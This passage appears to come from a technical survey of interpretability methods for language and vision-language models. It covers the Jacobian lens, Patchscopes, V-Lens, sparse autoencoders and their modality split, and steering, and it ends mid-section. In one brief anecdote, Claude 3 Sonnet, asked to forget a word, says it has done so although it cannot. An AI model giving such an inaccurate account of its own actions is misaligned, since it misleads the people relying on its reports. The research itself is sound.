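The Jacobian lens has one direction for each vocabulary entry. Since the vocabulary has more entries than a hidden state has dimensions, adding up enough of these directions could rebuild almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. They call the set of states that can be built this way the J-space.

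In the layers where the lens works best, the J-space part of the hidden states never accounted for more than 10% of their variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as "less than a tenth of the overall activity". A list of words therefore leaves most of the numerical content of a hidden state undescribed. However, *J-Space* notes that a tenth of the variance isn't the same as a tenth of the dimensions or a tenth of the information. A small part of a vector can strongly influence the answer, as the exchange of "spider" for "ant" showed.

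A word read from a model's hidden states can be correct even when the model's task doesn't depend on it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and either continued it or named a famous author who wrote in the same language. "Spanish" appeared among the readings about equally often in both tasks. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

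In the other experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed length. To break the lines in the right places, it has to keep track of their length. The Jacobian lens showed no numbers while the model did this, but it did show them when the researchers asked how long the lines were. So the lens can miss information that a model is using if the model isn't ready to put it into words.

Gurnee and colleagues list further limits:

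- Each direction stands for a single vocabulary entry. "Prompt injection" comes out as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not come out at all.
- The result is a list without grammar. If the readings were "dog", "cat" and "chase", they wouldn't tell us which animal was chasing the other.
- The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read it.
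- Even in the middle layers, some readings make no sense to anyone, and the researchers don't know why.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the method finds something significant inside models, but warns that people can easily read too much into results they interpret after the fact.

A revised version, the J++ lens, followed in October 2026. The original lens gives every position in the texts equal weight, and some positions add a lot of noise to the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The revision sorts each layer's hidden states into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also changes how the backward pass assigns influence, an idea from another variant called the R-lens, and filters out words that appear for no good reason. The result is still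 one linear map per layer. In the team's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary. The revision addresses noise, but it still returns a list of vocabulary entries, so it has the same trouble with relations and with concepts that have no short name.

### Descriptions in free text

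A language model can also describe a hidden state in full sentences instead of a list of words. In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, a researcher records the hidden state over the dog's ear, then runs the model on a separate prompt, such as a request to describe some object x. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the hidden state of x with the recorded one. The remaining layers process the request, and the model writes a description. The method requires no training, and each reading takes about as much compute as generating a short answer.

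The description also depends on the prompt and on everything else the model has learned. Braun and colleagues cite work showing that the model's priors can outweigh the inserted state. Suppose the hidden state contains only something like "brown fur". The model might still write "a brown dog lying on a sofa", because descriptions like this often continue that way. The sofa would then come from the model's learned associations. If the photograph does show a sofa, it would be very hard to notice that this detail did not come from the hidden state.

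An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. It receives a hidden state along with a question such as "What animal is this about?" and learns from examples with known answers. It is more flexible than a probe because one oracle can answer many different questions. But it can also learn which answers are usually right. If the answer to most animal questions in training was "dog", the oracle could do fairly well while ignoring the hidden state. The wording of a question can also give away part of the answer, as it can with probes.

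A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. One part of it turns a hidden state h into text, and another part tries to rebuild the hidden state from the text alone. Training reduces the difference between the two, which one can write as

L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V writes the description and R does the rebuilding. A description that omits something important should lead to a poor reconstruction, so the method has a built-in check that Patchscopes lacks.

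However, the check covers the two parts together and doesn't ensure that the text is true in the ordinary sense. The text could contain an invented detail that doesn't affect R's output. A phrase could also come to have a meaning for the two parts that no human reader would guess. In principle, "a quiet street" could come to stand for a certain texture, and the reconstruction would still be excellent.

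Gurnee and colleagues see the same trade-off in all three methods. Free text can express relations and multi-word concepts that the Jacobian lens can't, but producing it takes much more compute and carries a greater risk of fluent descriptions with no basis in the hidden state. A list like "spider, legs, claws" is harder to use, but each word has a score from a fixed calculation. Checking a free-text reading requires separate tests, such as giving the same prompt an unrelated hidden state and comparing the descriptions.

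### Pictures instead of words

Some of what a model represents about a scene may be easier to draw than to describe. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models that can also generate images might develop a visual counterpart to the J-space. Looking for visual content requires a way to turn a hidden state into a picture.

Diffusion Lens, from 2024, turns the hidden states of an image generator's text encoder into pictures. For the prompt "a lighthouse in fog", it takes the hidden states from an earlier layer of the encoder instead of the last one, applies the encoder's final normalization and has the diffusion model generate an image from the result. Pictures from successive layers show how the representation of the prompt develops. The method needs an image generator that already uses the text encoder being studied, so it can't be applied directly to a chatbot.

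In a unified model, the image generator already works from the language model's hidden states. Braun and colleagues use this connection in V-Lens, which they published in November 2026. Their opening example is the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The models answer "Africa" without writing the word "elephant". To find out whether the hidden state at "animal" contains the elephant, V-Lens goes through these steps:

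1. Run the model on the question and record the hidden state h at "animal" as it enters layer l.
2. Adjust it so that it has the usual centre and spread of hidden states at another layer, R.
3. Start a separate drawing request, "a photo of a thing".
4. When the request reaches layer R, replace the hidden state of "thing" with the adjusted one.
5. Let the model finish processing the request and draw the picture.

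In the example, the picture shows an elephant.

The adjustment in step 2 is necessary because hidden states at different layers have different averages and sizes. With x = h − μ(l), where μ(l) is the average hidden state at layer l, the new state is

v = μ(R) + s(R) · Dx / ‖Dx‖

The matrix D multiplies each entry of x by the ratio of that entry's typical spread at layer R to its typical spread at layer l. The number s(R) is the typical distance between a hidden state at layer R and the average hidden state at that layer. All these values come from about a hundred ordinary text passages, so V-Lens needs no training on pictures.

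Here is the calculation with two dimensions instead of several thousand. Let the hidden state be (5, 2) and the average at its layer (3, 1), so that x = (2, 1). Suppose the two entries have spreads of 2 and 1 at this layer, and 3 and 4 at layer R. Then D multiplies the first entry by 1.5 and the second by 4, which gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the usual distance at layer R is 10 and the average there is (1, −2), the state that replaces "thing" is (1, −2) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 6).

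The researchers chose layer R separately for each model. They took the hidden states of 12 easily drawn words, such as "piano" and "penguin", from a plain sentence, inserted them at various layers and checked the resulting pictures with CLIP. They set R to the latest layer at which all 12 pictures were correct. This was the last layer in Show-o2 and layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL, where inserting the hidden states at layer 16 or later produced no correct pictures.

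#### What V-Lens can and can't draw

The elephant example is one of the better cases. For a stricter test, Braun and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of questions that describe different things but end their descriptions with the same word. One question might describe an animal with a long trunk and the other a tall plant with a thick trunk. V-Lens read the hidden state at "trunk" in both. Such a pair counted as a success only if one set of pictures showed an elephant and the other a tree.

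Another test used 20 words with two meanings. Each word appeared twice in a sentence, as in a whiskered seal and a red wax seal, and both pictures had to show the right meaning. The researchers tried each sentence in both orders and averaged the results, so scores can include half points.

In both tests, V-Lens drew three pictures from each hidden state, and at least two had to be right for the state to pass. Three vision-language models judged the pictures by majority vote. The majority vote was correct on 146 of 156 pictures with known content, and each of three human raters agreed with it on at least 88% of a sample of 600.

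| Model | Unnamed objects, of 30 pairs | By chance | Two meanings, of 20 words | By chance | Seconds per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL | 2 | 1 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 9 |
| Show-o2 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 110 (on four GPUs) |

The chance figures come from randomly swapping the correct answers within each pair or word. They are very close to half the scores, so V-Lens almost never drew both correct objects but swapped them. When it failed, at least one hidden state usually produced something else. With so few successes, the results for unnamed objects in BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 could still be due to chance (p = 0.25 and 0.064).

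V-Lens is therefore fairly good at showing which meaning the model is using for a word such as "seal", which names both things it can mean. It is much worse at showing an object that the model has to infer, such as the elephant or tree that a "trunk" belongs to.

Other tests of inferred objects gave mixed results. On up to 16 questions like the one about the biggest land animal, V-Lens drew the unnamed object at the last word of the description in at least two thirds of cases in all five models. On a new, larger set of questions, it succeeded only 33% of the time on average across three models, even though the researchers counted a success at any of several layers. The questions and the judging differed, so it's hard to say which figure is more typical. The lower figure comes from more questions, which the researchers wrote to check a choice they had already made.

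That larger test also compared V-Lens with simpler methods. Inserting the hidden state without adjustment recovered 25% of the objects, and a version of Diffusion Lens adapted to these models recovered 11%. Drawing only the word, such as "animal", without its hidden state recovered 3%. If BAGEL usually drew an elephant when asked for an animal, we could learn nothing about the question from a picture of an elephant. The low score for words alone rules this out for most of the successes.

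When a generator draws a picture from a hidden state, some of the details may come from the generator itself. It has to fill every pixel, so it will give an elephant a size, a posture and a background whether or not the hidden state contains any of these. Drawing several pictures with different starting noise helps a little, since details that change between pictures probably don't come from the hidden state. Details that stay the same may come from the hidden state or from a strong tendency in the generator.

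Braun and colleagues also applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens to the same hidden states. These text lenses ranked the unnamed object among their ten most likely words for at most 4 questions per model. They might do better at other layers, because the comparison used the layers that suit V-Lens. In several models these are early layers, where text lenses tend to return noise, and in Show-o2 it is the last layer, where they mostly return the next word.

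V-Lens's results also depend on the layer. In Show-o2, just before the answer, V-Lens showed the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. It could still draw all 15 objects at both layers when a plain sentence named them. By the last layer, the hidden state had probably changed from representing the intermediate concept to representing the answer, much as the Jacobian lens's readings change to the next word at the end of a model.

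Both lenses can also reveal a concept at the position of an unrelated word. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the Jacobian lens returned "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". In a similar experiment, Braun and colleagues told Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying an unrelated sentence. V-Lens produced three pictures from the word "the" in the copy, and all three showed a bicycle. No bicycle appeared when the instruction mentioned a rose or when there was no instruction. Someone who reads only the obviously relevant positions may therefore miss the concept.

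Reading every position with V-Lens is slow. For a ten-token question, making three pictures for each token at each of BAGEL's 28 layers would produce 840 pictures and take about two hours on one GPU. LatentLens takes a fraction of a second for a whole photograph.

#### Training a model through its pictures

V-Lens often fails to show what a pronoun refers to. Braun and colleagues tested it on pairs of texts such as "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it" and the same text ending in "He lit it". They read the hidden state at "it", which should show the sandwich in the first case and the candle in the second. This worked for 16 of 20 pairs in Show-o2, but for only 4 in SenseNova-U1 and none in BAGEL or HunyuanImage-3.0. The last three models often named the right object when asked, so they had the information somewhere.

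The researchers then trained the models to produce the right picture, a procedure they call lens tuning. They take a picture of the correct object, convert it to its code z and mix it with noise ε to get z_t = (1 − t)z + tε. The generator receives the noisy code together with a drawing request that contains the adjusted hidden state from "it". The loss is the usual one for flow matching:

L = E ‖f(z_t, t, c(h)) − (ε − z)‖²

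Here f is the image generator, which stays frozen, and c(h) is the drawing request with the hidden state inserted. Training changes only small added weights in the text layers before layer R, so it can reduce the loss only by making the hidden state at "it" lead to a better picture of the object.

On 120 new pairs, the success rate rose from 2% to 86% in BAGEL, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage-3.0. It was lower, at 70–84%, for verbs that hadn't appeared in training. The pictures may not be essential, since training the hidden state at "it" to resemble the hidden state of the object's name worked nearly as well in many tests and better in a few. Training the models to write the object's name barely changed the pictures. A model can thus learn to give the right answer without the right object becoming visible at "it", perhaps because the answer draws on other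 positions.

Lens tuning can also change what a model writes. In one set of 80 short stories, a slice of white bread goes into a toaster or stays in its bag, and the model is asked whether the bread is now white or brown. After training on pictures of the correct outcome, Show-o2 answered 49.6% of the questions correctly, up from 36.3%. After training on pictures of the wrong outcome, it scored 34.6%, so the content of the pictures seems to have mattered. In HunyuanImage-3.0, correct pictures raised the score from 40.0% to 50.8%, but wrong pictures also raised it to 47.5%, so most of the gain from correct pictures must have come from something other than what they showed. The researchers tested both models on the stories they had used for training, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to new ones.

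Lens tuning has a drawback for explaining an existing model, because it changes the hidden states that the lens then reads. A correct picture from the tuned BAGEL is evidence about the tuned model, not the original. The only result for the original is still the score of 0 out of 20, and Braun and colleagues warn that such a failure doesn't show that the information is missing. The hidden state at "it" may contain information about the sandwich in a form that the generator can't draw, or the model may keep that information at "ate".

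## Splitting vision-language representations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from unlabelled hidden states. It describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of these directions, which are called features. A probe finds only the concept it was trained on, and a text lens returns only descriptions from a list of candidates, but a sparse autoencoder learns its features without either, and researchers name them afterwards.

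The method assumes that models store concepts in superposition and that only a few concepts are present at a time.

### Training a dictionary and using it

The standard design has two layers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder computes an activation for every feature i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

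Here x is the hidden state, eᵢ is a list of learned weights and cᵢ is a learned offset. ReLU leaves most features inactive. The decoder then adds up the directions dᵢ of the active features, along with a fixed vector b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimizes the loss

L = E [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using features. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could reproduce every hidden state perfectly and reveal nothing. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

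Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the dictionary has three features: dog (1, 0), sofa (0, 1) and street (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with an offset of −0.2 each, and b is zero. For the hidden state (2.1, 1.2), the calculation goes like this:

| Feature | Before ReLU | Activation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9 | 1.9 | (1.9, 0) |
| Sofa | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 1.0 | (0, 1.0) |
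| Street | −2.22 − 0.2 = −2.42 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (1.9, 1.0), with a squared error of 0.08. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 2.9 = 1.16 and the loss is 1.24. With offsets of zero, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.4 × 3.3 = 1.32. Training therefore pushes activations slightly too low, a known flaw called shrinkage. Many newer autoencoders avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations, a rule called TopK. With k = 1 and no offsets, the example would keep the dog at 2.1 and lose the sofa, for a squared error of 1.44.

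The researcher has to choose the dictionary size and either λ or k, with no known set of true features to check these choices against. A low loss doesn't guarantee that people will understand the learned features.

Researchers can also steer a model with a feature by setting its activation to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the usual recipe, which rebuilds the hidden state with the changed activation and then adds the original reconstruction error back. Because the decoder only adds things up, this comes to

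x_new = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Raising the dog feature from 1.9 to 5 changes the hidden state from (2.1, 1.2) to (5.2, 1.2). The part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays unchanged.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and what followed

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did.

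The best-known feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the dictionary's training data contained no images. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming error, and turning it up made the model report an error in correct code.

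It was surprising that a dictionary trained on text worked on images at all. This is good evidence that Sonnet sometimes uses the same direction for text about a thing and a picture of it, but much weaker evidence about how often it does so. The published cases were examples, and Templeton and colleagues called the observation very preliminary. The dictionary also had no features reserved for images, so a photograph could only activate features learned from text, or none, and the experiment was very unlikely to find a separate set of visual features.

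For about a year afterwards, many people used "interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" almost interchangeably. Google DeepMind released dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, and other groups trained dictionaries on CLIP, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, this time with images in the training data. However, many of the features in these multimodal dictionaries responded only to images or only to text, and in 2025 several comparisons found that simpler methods did better. Anthropic shifted its effort to transcoders, a related design that rebuilds the output of a model component from its input.

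### Naming features automatically

Nobody can look through 100,000 features by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, worked with a dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, with 256 active at a time. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run pictures with questions and answers through the model, and average each feature's activation separately over the image patches and the text tokens.
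2. For each feature, pick the five examples with the highest image average and the five with the highest text average.
3. Black out the patches where the feature is inactive, or put brackets around the words where it is active, and ask a larger vision-language model what the examples have in common.
4. Use CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, to check whether the proposed name fits these examples better than the names of other features do.
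5. If a feature has both an image name and a text name, count it as multimodal when both models give the two names a similarity above 0.8.

Of the first 5,000 features, 2,291 were classified as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, and the rest got no name. The multimodal count depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 249 features with two names, 223 would count as multimodal at a cutoff of 0.7, but only 23 at 0.9.

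In step 3, the larger model also receives the question and answer that belong to each picture, which seems to help a lot. CLIP ranked a feature's own name first 45% of the time, compared with 15% for an earlier method that supplied only the masked pictures. The new method proposed about 600 visual names, against 1,391 for the earlier one, which probably made it easier to rank first and may explain part of the gain. The question and answer may also have supplied a name that the visible patches didn't support. A full run took about 30 hours on two high-end GPUs, so covering the whole dictionary at the same rate would take about a month.

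A name based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly describes its weaker activations less well. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well passages fitted a feature's name, and the fit was very good for high activations and worse for low ones. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

A more serious problem is that two features can have nearly the same strongest examples and do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, describe two transcoder features that were both active on "green" when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing, because it dealt with the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing the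 second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, rankings based on each feature's strongest examples scored 0.457. This is close to guessing, though the researchers had picked the groups to be hard. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. A name taken from examples is a hypothesis about when a feature is active, and what the feature does needs a separate test.

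### Why images and text get separate features

Researchers call the separation between images and texts in CLIP's shared space the modality gap. The modality split is a problem in the feature dictionary, where one feature activates for pictures of dogs and another for the word "dog". Someone who monitors only the picture feature will miss every mention of a dog in text.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that an autoencoder that learns separate image and text features for one concept is representing the embeddings correctly, because the same concept often has one direction for images and another for text. They trained separate autoencoders on the image and text embeddings of CLIP and three similar models, then compared the directions of the learned features. Features that tended to be active together on a photograph and its caption had more similar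 directions than other pairs did, but the directions rarely coincided, even for pairs whose activations had a correlation of 0.8 or more.

They also compared image and text features without relying on these correlations. For each of 65 human-labelled object categories, they picked the image feature and the text feature that best distinguished examples of the category from other examples. The average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the two features was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Identical directions would have a distance of 0 and perpendicular ones a distance of 1.

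Two autoencoders can learn different directions because their training started from different random numbers. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared autoencoders trained separately on the same modality, and found smaller distances than between images and text. The paired features might also stand for slightly different things, which is harder to rule out. The feature that best picks out photographs of dogs might respond to fur, or to dogs on grass, while the text feature responds to the word "dog". Such mismatches could account for some of the 0.511.

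The difference between a concept's image and text directions is closely related to the modality gap. Lee and colleagues model an image embedding as x = Σ zᵢφᵢ and its caption's embedding as y = Σ zᵢψᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of concept i and φᵢ and ψᵢ are its directions for images and text. If φᵢ and ψᵢ were the same for every concept, each image would have the same embedding as its caption, and there would be no gap. The model is simplified because it gives an image and its caption the same concept strengths, although captions leave out most of what an image shows.

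#### What forcing a shared feature costs

Suppose the direction for "dog" is (1, 0) in images and (0.5, 0.87) in text, 60 degrees apart. An autoencoder with enough features can give each direction its own and reconstruct every dog perfectly with only one feature active at a time. The loss does not favor using the same feature for both. Lee and colleagues prove that when concepts are rare and the dictionary has at least two features per concept, giving each direction its own feature is close to optimal.

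A smaller dictionary doesn't solve the problem of the same concept getting separate features for images and text. It forces some directions to share a feature, but the autoencoder groups directions that are close together, whatever they mean. It might group pictures of dogs with pictures of wolves instead of with the word "dog".

Other researchers have added a term to the loss that rewards shared activations. The best shared direction for our dog lies halfway between its image and text directions, at (0.87, 0.5). An image embedding of (2, 0) then gets an activation of 1.73 and a reconstruction of (1.5, 0.87). The squared error is 1, a quarter of the embedding's squared length of 4. In general, the squared error is (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length, where ρ is the cosine between the image and text directions. At the average distance Lee and colleagues measured, that is about 26%.

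The change is also abrupt. For a single concept, they show that a small weight on the extra term leaves the two features unchanged, but past a threshold the best solution jumps to the single halfway direction. For one of the two terms they analyse, the threshold is 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or 0.67 in our example. With the other term, increasing the weight further eventually switches the concept off for both images and text.

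### Ways to recover shared features

Lee and colleagues propose training one autoencoder on images and another on text, instead of using a single dictionary for both. They record which features are active together on matching image-text pairs, then use a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of image and text features with the highest total correlation. They renumber the text features accordingly, which doesn't change any feature's direction.

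They tested this on CLIP embeddings, keeping the total number of weights equal across methods. In the retrieval tests, they used a photograph's features to find its caption among all the captions in the collection, or the other way round. The last column gives accuracy at classifying photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Caption found first | Photograph found first | Classification |
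| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy term | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse term | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate dictionaries, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate dictionaries, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The zeros are expected because, before matching, feature 17 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 17 in the other. After matching, retrieval is more than twice as good as with any shared dictionary, without increasing reconstruction error. The group-sparse term does slightly better at classification but has the largest error.

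One-to-one matching gives every live image feature a partner where possible, including features for things that captions rarely mention, such as blur. The method also needs paired activations. CLIP produces one vector for a photograph and one for its caption, but LLaVA has 576 visual tokens and a varying number of words, with no way to know in advance which token should go with which word. Using the method inside a generative model would require averaging the activations or pairing them some other way.

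Matching pursuit keeps a single dictionary and changes how the encoder picks features. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the usual encoder, which computes all activations at once, with a sequence of steps:

1. Start with the whole hidden state as the remainder r.
2. Find the feature whose direction d has the largest dot product with r.
3. Add r · d to that feature's activation and subtract (r · d) d from the remainder.
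4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a picture of a dog has the embedding (1, 2) and its caption (1, −2), where the second number reflects only the modality. If the dictionary contains "picture" (0, 1), "text" (0, −1) and "dog" (1, 0), the first step removes the modality and leaves (1, 0) for both, so the next step picks "dog" each time. Costa and colleagues hypothesize that something like this happens in practice.

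Costa and colleagues gave each feature a modality score, its average activation on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and text. Most scores were close to 0 or 1 with ordinary autoencoders trained on CLIP, but many more lay in between with matching pursuit. Matching pursuit also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active features. A middling score shows only that a feature responds to both modalities, possibly to different concepts, such as dogs in images and streets in text. Costa and colleagues say they didn't set out to build a better autoencoder in general, and that the method may work badly where concepts don't build on one another. Because it picks the best feature at each step, it can also miss a better combination.

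Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied the generative model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and began by observing that its visual features are less coherent than its textual ones. An ordinary dictionary at layer 15 scored 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images on a measure of how well a feature's examples belong together. For example, a visual feature for a park bench might also respond to patches of grass.

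Their remedy first groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another into regions. Two extra loss terms then encourage each feature to cover a whole region and different regions to use different features. At layer 15, the average overlap between a region and its best-matching feature rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some improvement was likely because the training directly rewards features that fill regions. The text result is more interesting because the extra terms apply only to image patches, yet the share of features whose image and text explanations agreed rose by 4.3% at layer 5. That gain is modest, and the method has no step for handling concepts whose directions differ between modalities.

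These results come from different models and measures, so we can't use them to rank the remedies. For CLIP-style embeddings, the evidence is clearest for separate dictionaries, because they improved performance on a task that requires the features to correspond.

A different approach describes images with a fixed vocabulary of text concepts instead of learning features. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GRACE. Each concept has a name from the start. But the modality gap is a problem here too, since no sum of text vectors can fully rebuild an image embedding. GRACE is therefore designed only to preserve how similar images are to one another, and it rotates the text concepts to better fit the region where image embeddings lie. It can't find concepts outside its vocabulary, and finding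 such concepts was the main reason to learn a dictionary.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons to train a dictionary. It needs to be trained only once to yield millions of features, while a probe needs new labelled examples for every concept. It can also reveal features nobody thought to look for. They once asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it responded that it had. One feature active just before the response represented inner conflict. When they increased that feature's activation, the model output the word and an explanation that it couldn't forget.

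They also compared their features with directions obtained by subtracting the hidden states of a few contrasting examples. These directions mostly failed to steer the model. With more examples, such directions did better than the features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models and gave the methods that learn from labels 144 examples per concept. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes it zero. For detection, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

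| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing it in the prompt, or asking a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

This is a poor result for a method that takes much more computation to train than a difference of averages, especially since the concepts came from the dictionaries' own feature names. The row with features chosen from labelled examples suggests that bad names caused most of the failure in detection, and Wu and colleagues partly blame automatic naming. Better selection did not improve steering. The detection test also seems to have been easy, since counting words did so well.

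Jørgensen and Hansen published a reply in May 2026. Using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, they matched each feature in a Gemma 2 dictionary with the user-assigned tag that best fitted the posts where it was active. They kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, though lower than prompting. When they used 100 random features with their public names, the scores were about as low as before.

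The reply shows that well-named features can steer a model, but not that a dictionary will contain a good feature for a concept someone needs, because it relies on the 50 best matches rather than a sample of concepts like AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a feature has the right name.

Dictionaries have done no better at probing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peirone and colleagues cite another study as a reason to doubt that sparse features do more than match simple baselines. That study covered cases where a dictionary might be expected to help, because labelled data are scarce,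 noisy or unbalanced, or because conditions change after training.

These tests all start from a concept someone already has in mind, which gives a labelled probe the advantage. They do not show whether dictionaries are good at discovering concepts no one had in mind, which is the strongest argument for using them. The tests also concern text, and the multimodal studies described above mostly compare one dictionary with another.

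A second training run may discover different features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper on this by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. One reason is that different solutions often minimize the loss equally well. If two features have the same direction, an activation of 2 on one gives the same loss as an activation of 1 on each. Runs can also learn broader or narrower concepts, such as "dog" in one and several breeds in another.

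LLaVA may represent watermarks even if a dictionary for it has no watermark feature, and another run might produce one. A feature can be real even if other runs don't produce it. It still needs its own evidence, such as a steering test, especially because sparse autoencoders can produce readable features even from networks with random weights.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's hidden states, so it missed up to 35%. Some newer dictionaries score far higher, and those of Liao and colleagues exceed 99% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Such percentages are hard to compare between models because, if a few dimensions vary much more than all the others, an autoencoder can score very well by reconstructing only those few.

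Shrinkage accounts for some of the error, and missing features probably account for more. Templeton and colleagues thought their largest dictionary might be several orders of magnitude too small. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than it took to train Sonnet.

An ordinary encoder of any size may be unable to recover some of the remainder. Costa and colleagues discuss concepts that a hidden state contains but no single weighted sum can read from it. They see matching pursuit's better reconstructions as indirect evidence that its step-by-step encoder picks up some of these concepts.

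A list of active features can look complete and still omit information that the model's answer depends on. The list for our photograph might be "dog, sofa, lamp", but the model's later layers receive the full hidden state, including everything the dictionary does not reconstruct.

Forcing images and text to share a feature adds to this hidden part. In the example with the halfway direction, the error is (0.5, −0.87) for the picture of a dog and (−0.5, 0.87), exactly the opposite, for an equally strong "dog" in text. The shared feature has the same activation in both cases, so the features alone don't show whether the input was an image or text. A later layer could still use the error alone to distinguish them.

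## Finding features inside image and video generators

A vision-language model computes its hidden states for a photograph once, but an image generator runs the same layers again at every denoising step. The middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on an 8 × 8 grid, with a vector of 1,280 numbers at each position. Over 50 steps, it computes 3,200 of these vectors for a single picture.

At step 1 the block processes pure noise, so a direction that represents a tower at step 40 may have a different effect or no effect at step 1. Researchers therefore need evidence for a feature at each stage where they want to use it.

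The network also usually runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one (∅). To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the software exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + ω (ε(prompt) − ε(∅))

The studies of Stable Diffusion described below set ω to 7.5. Changing the hidden states in the run with the prompt leaves the other run unchanged, so an edit may need to be strong to show up in the picture.

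### Choosing a block, a step and something to decompose

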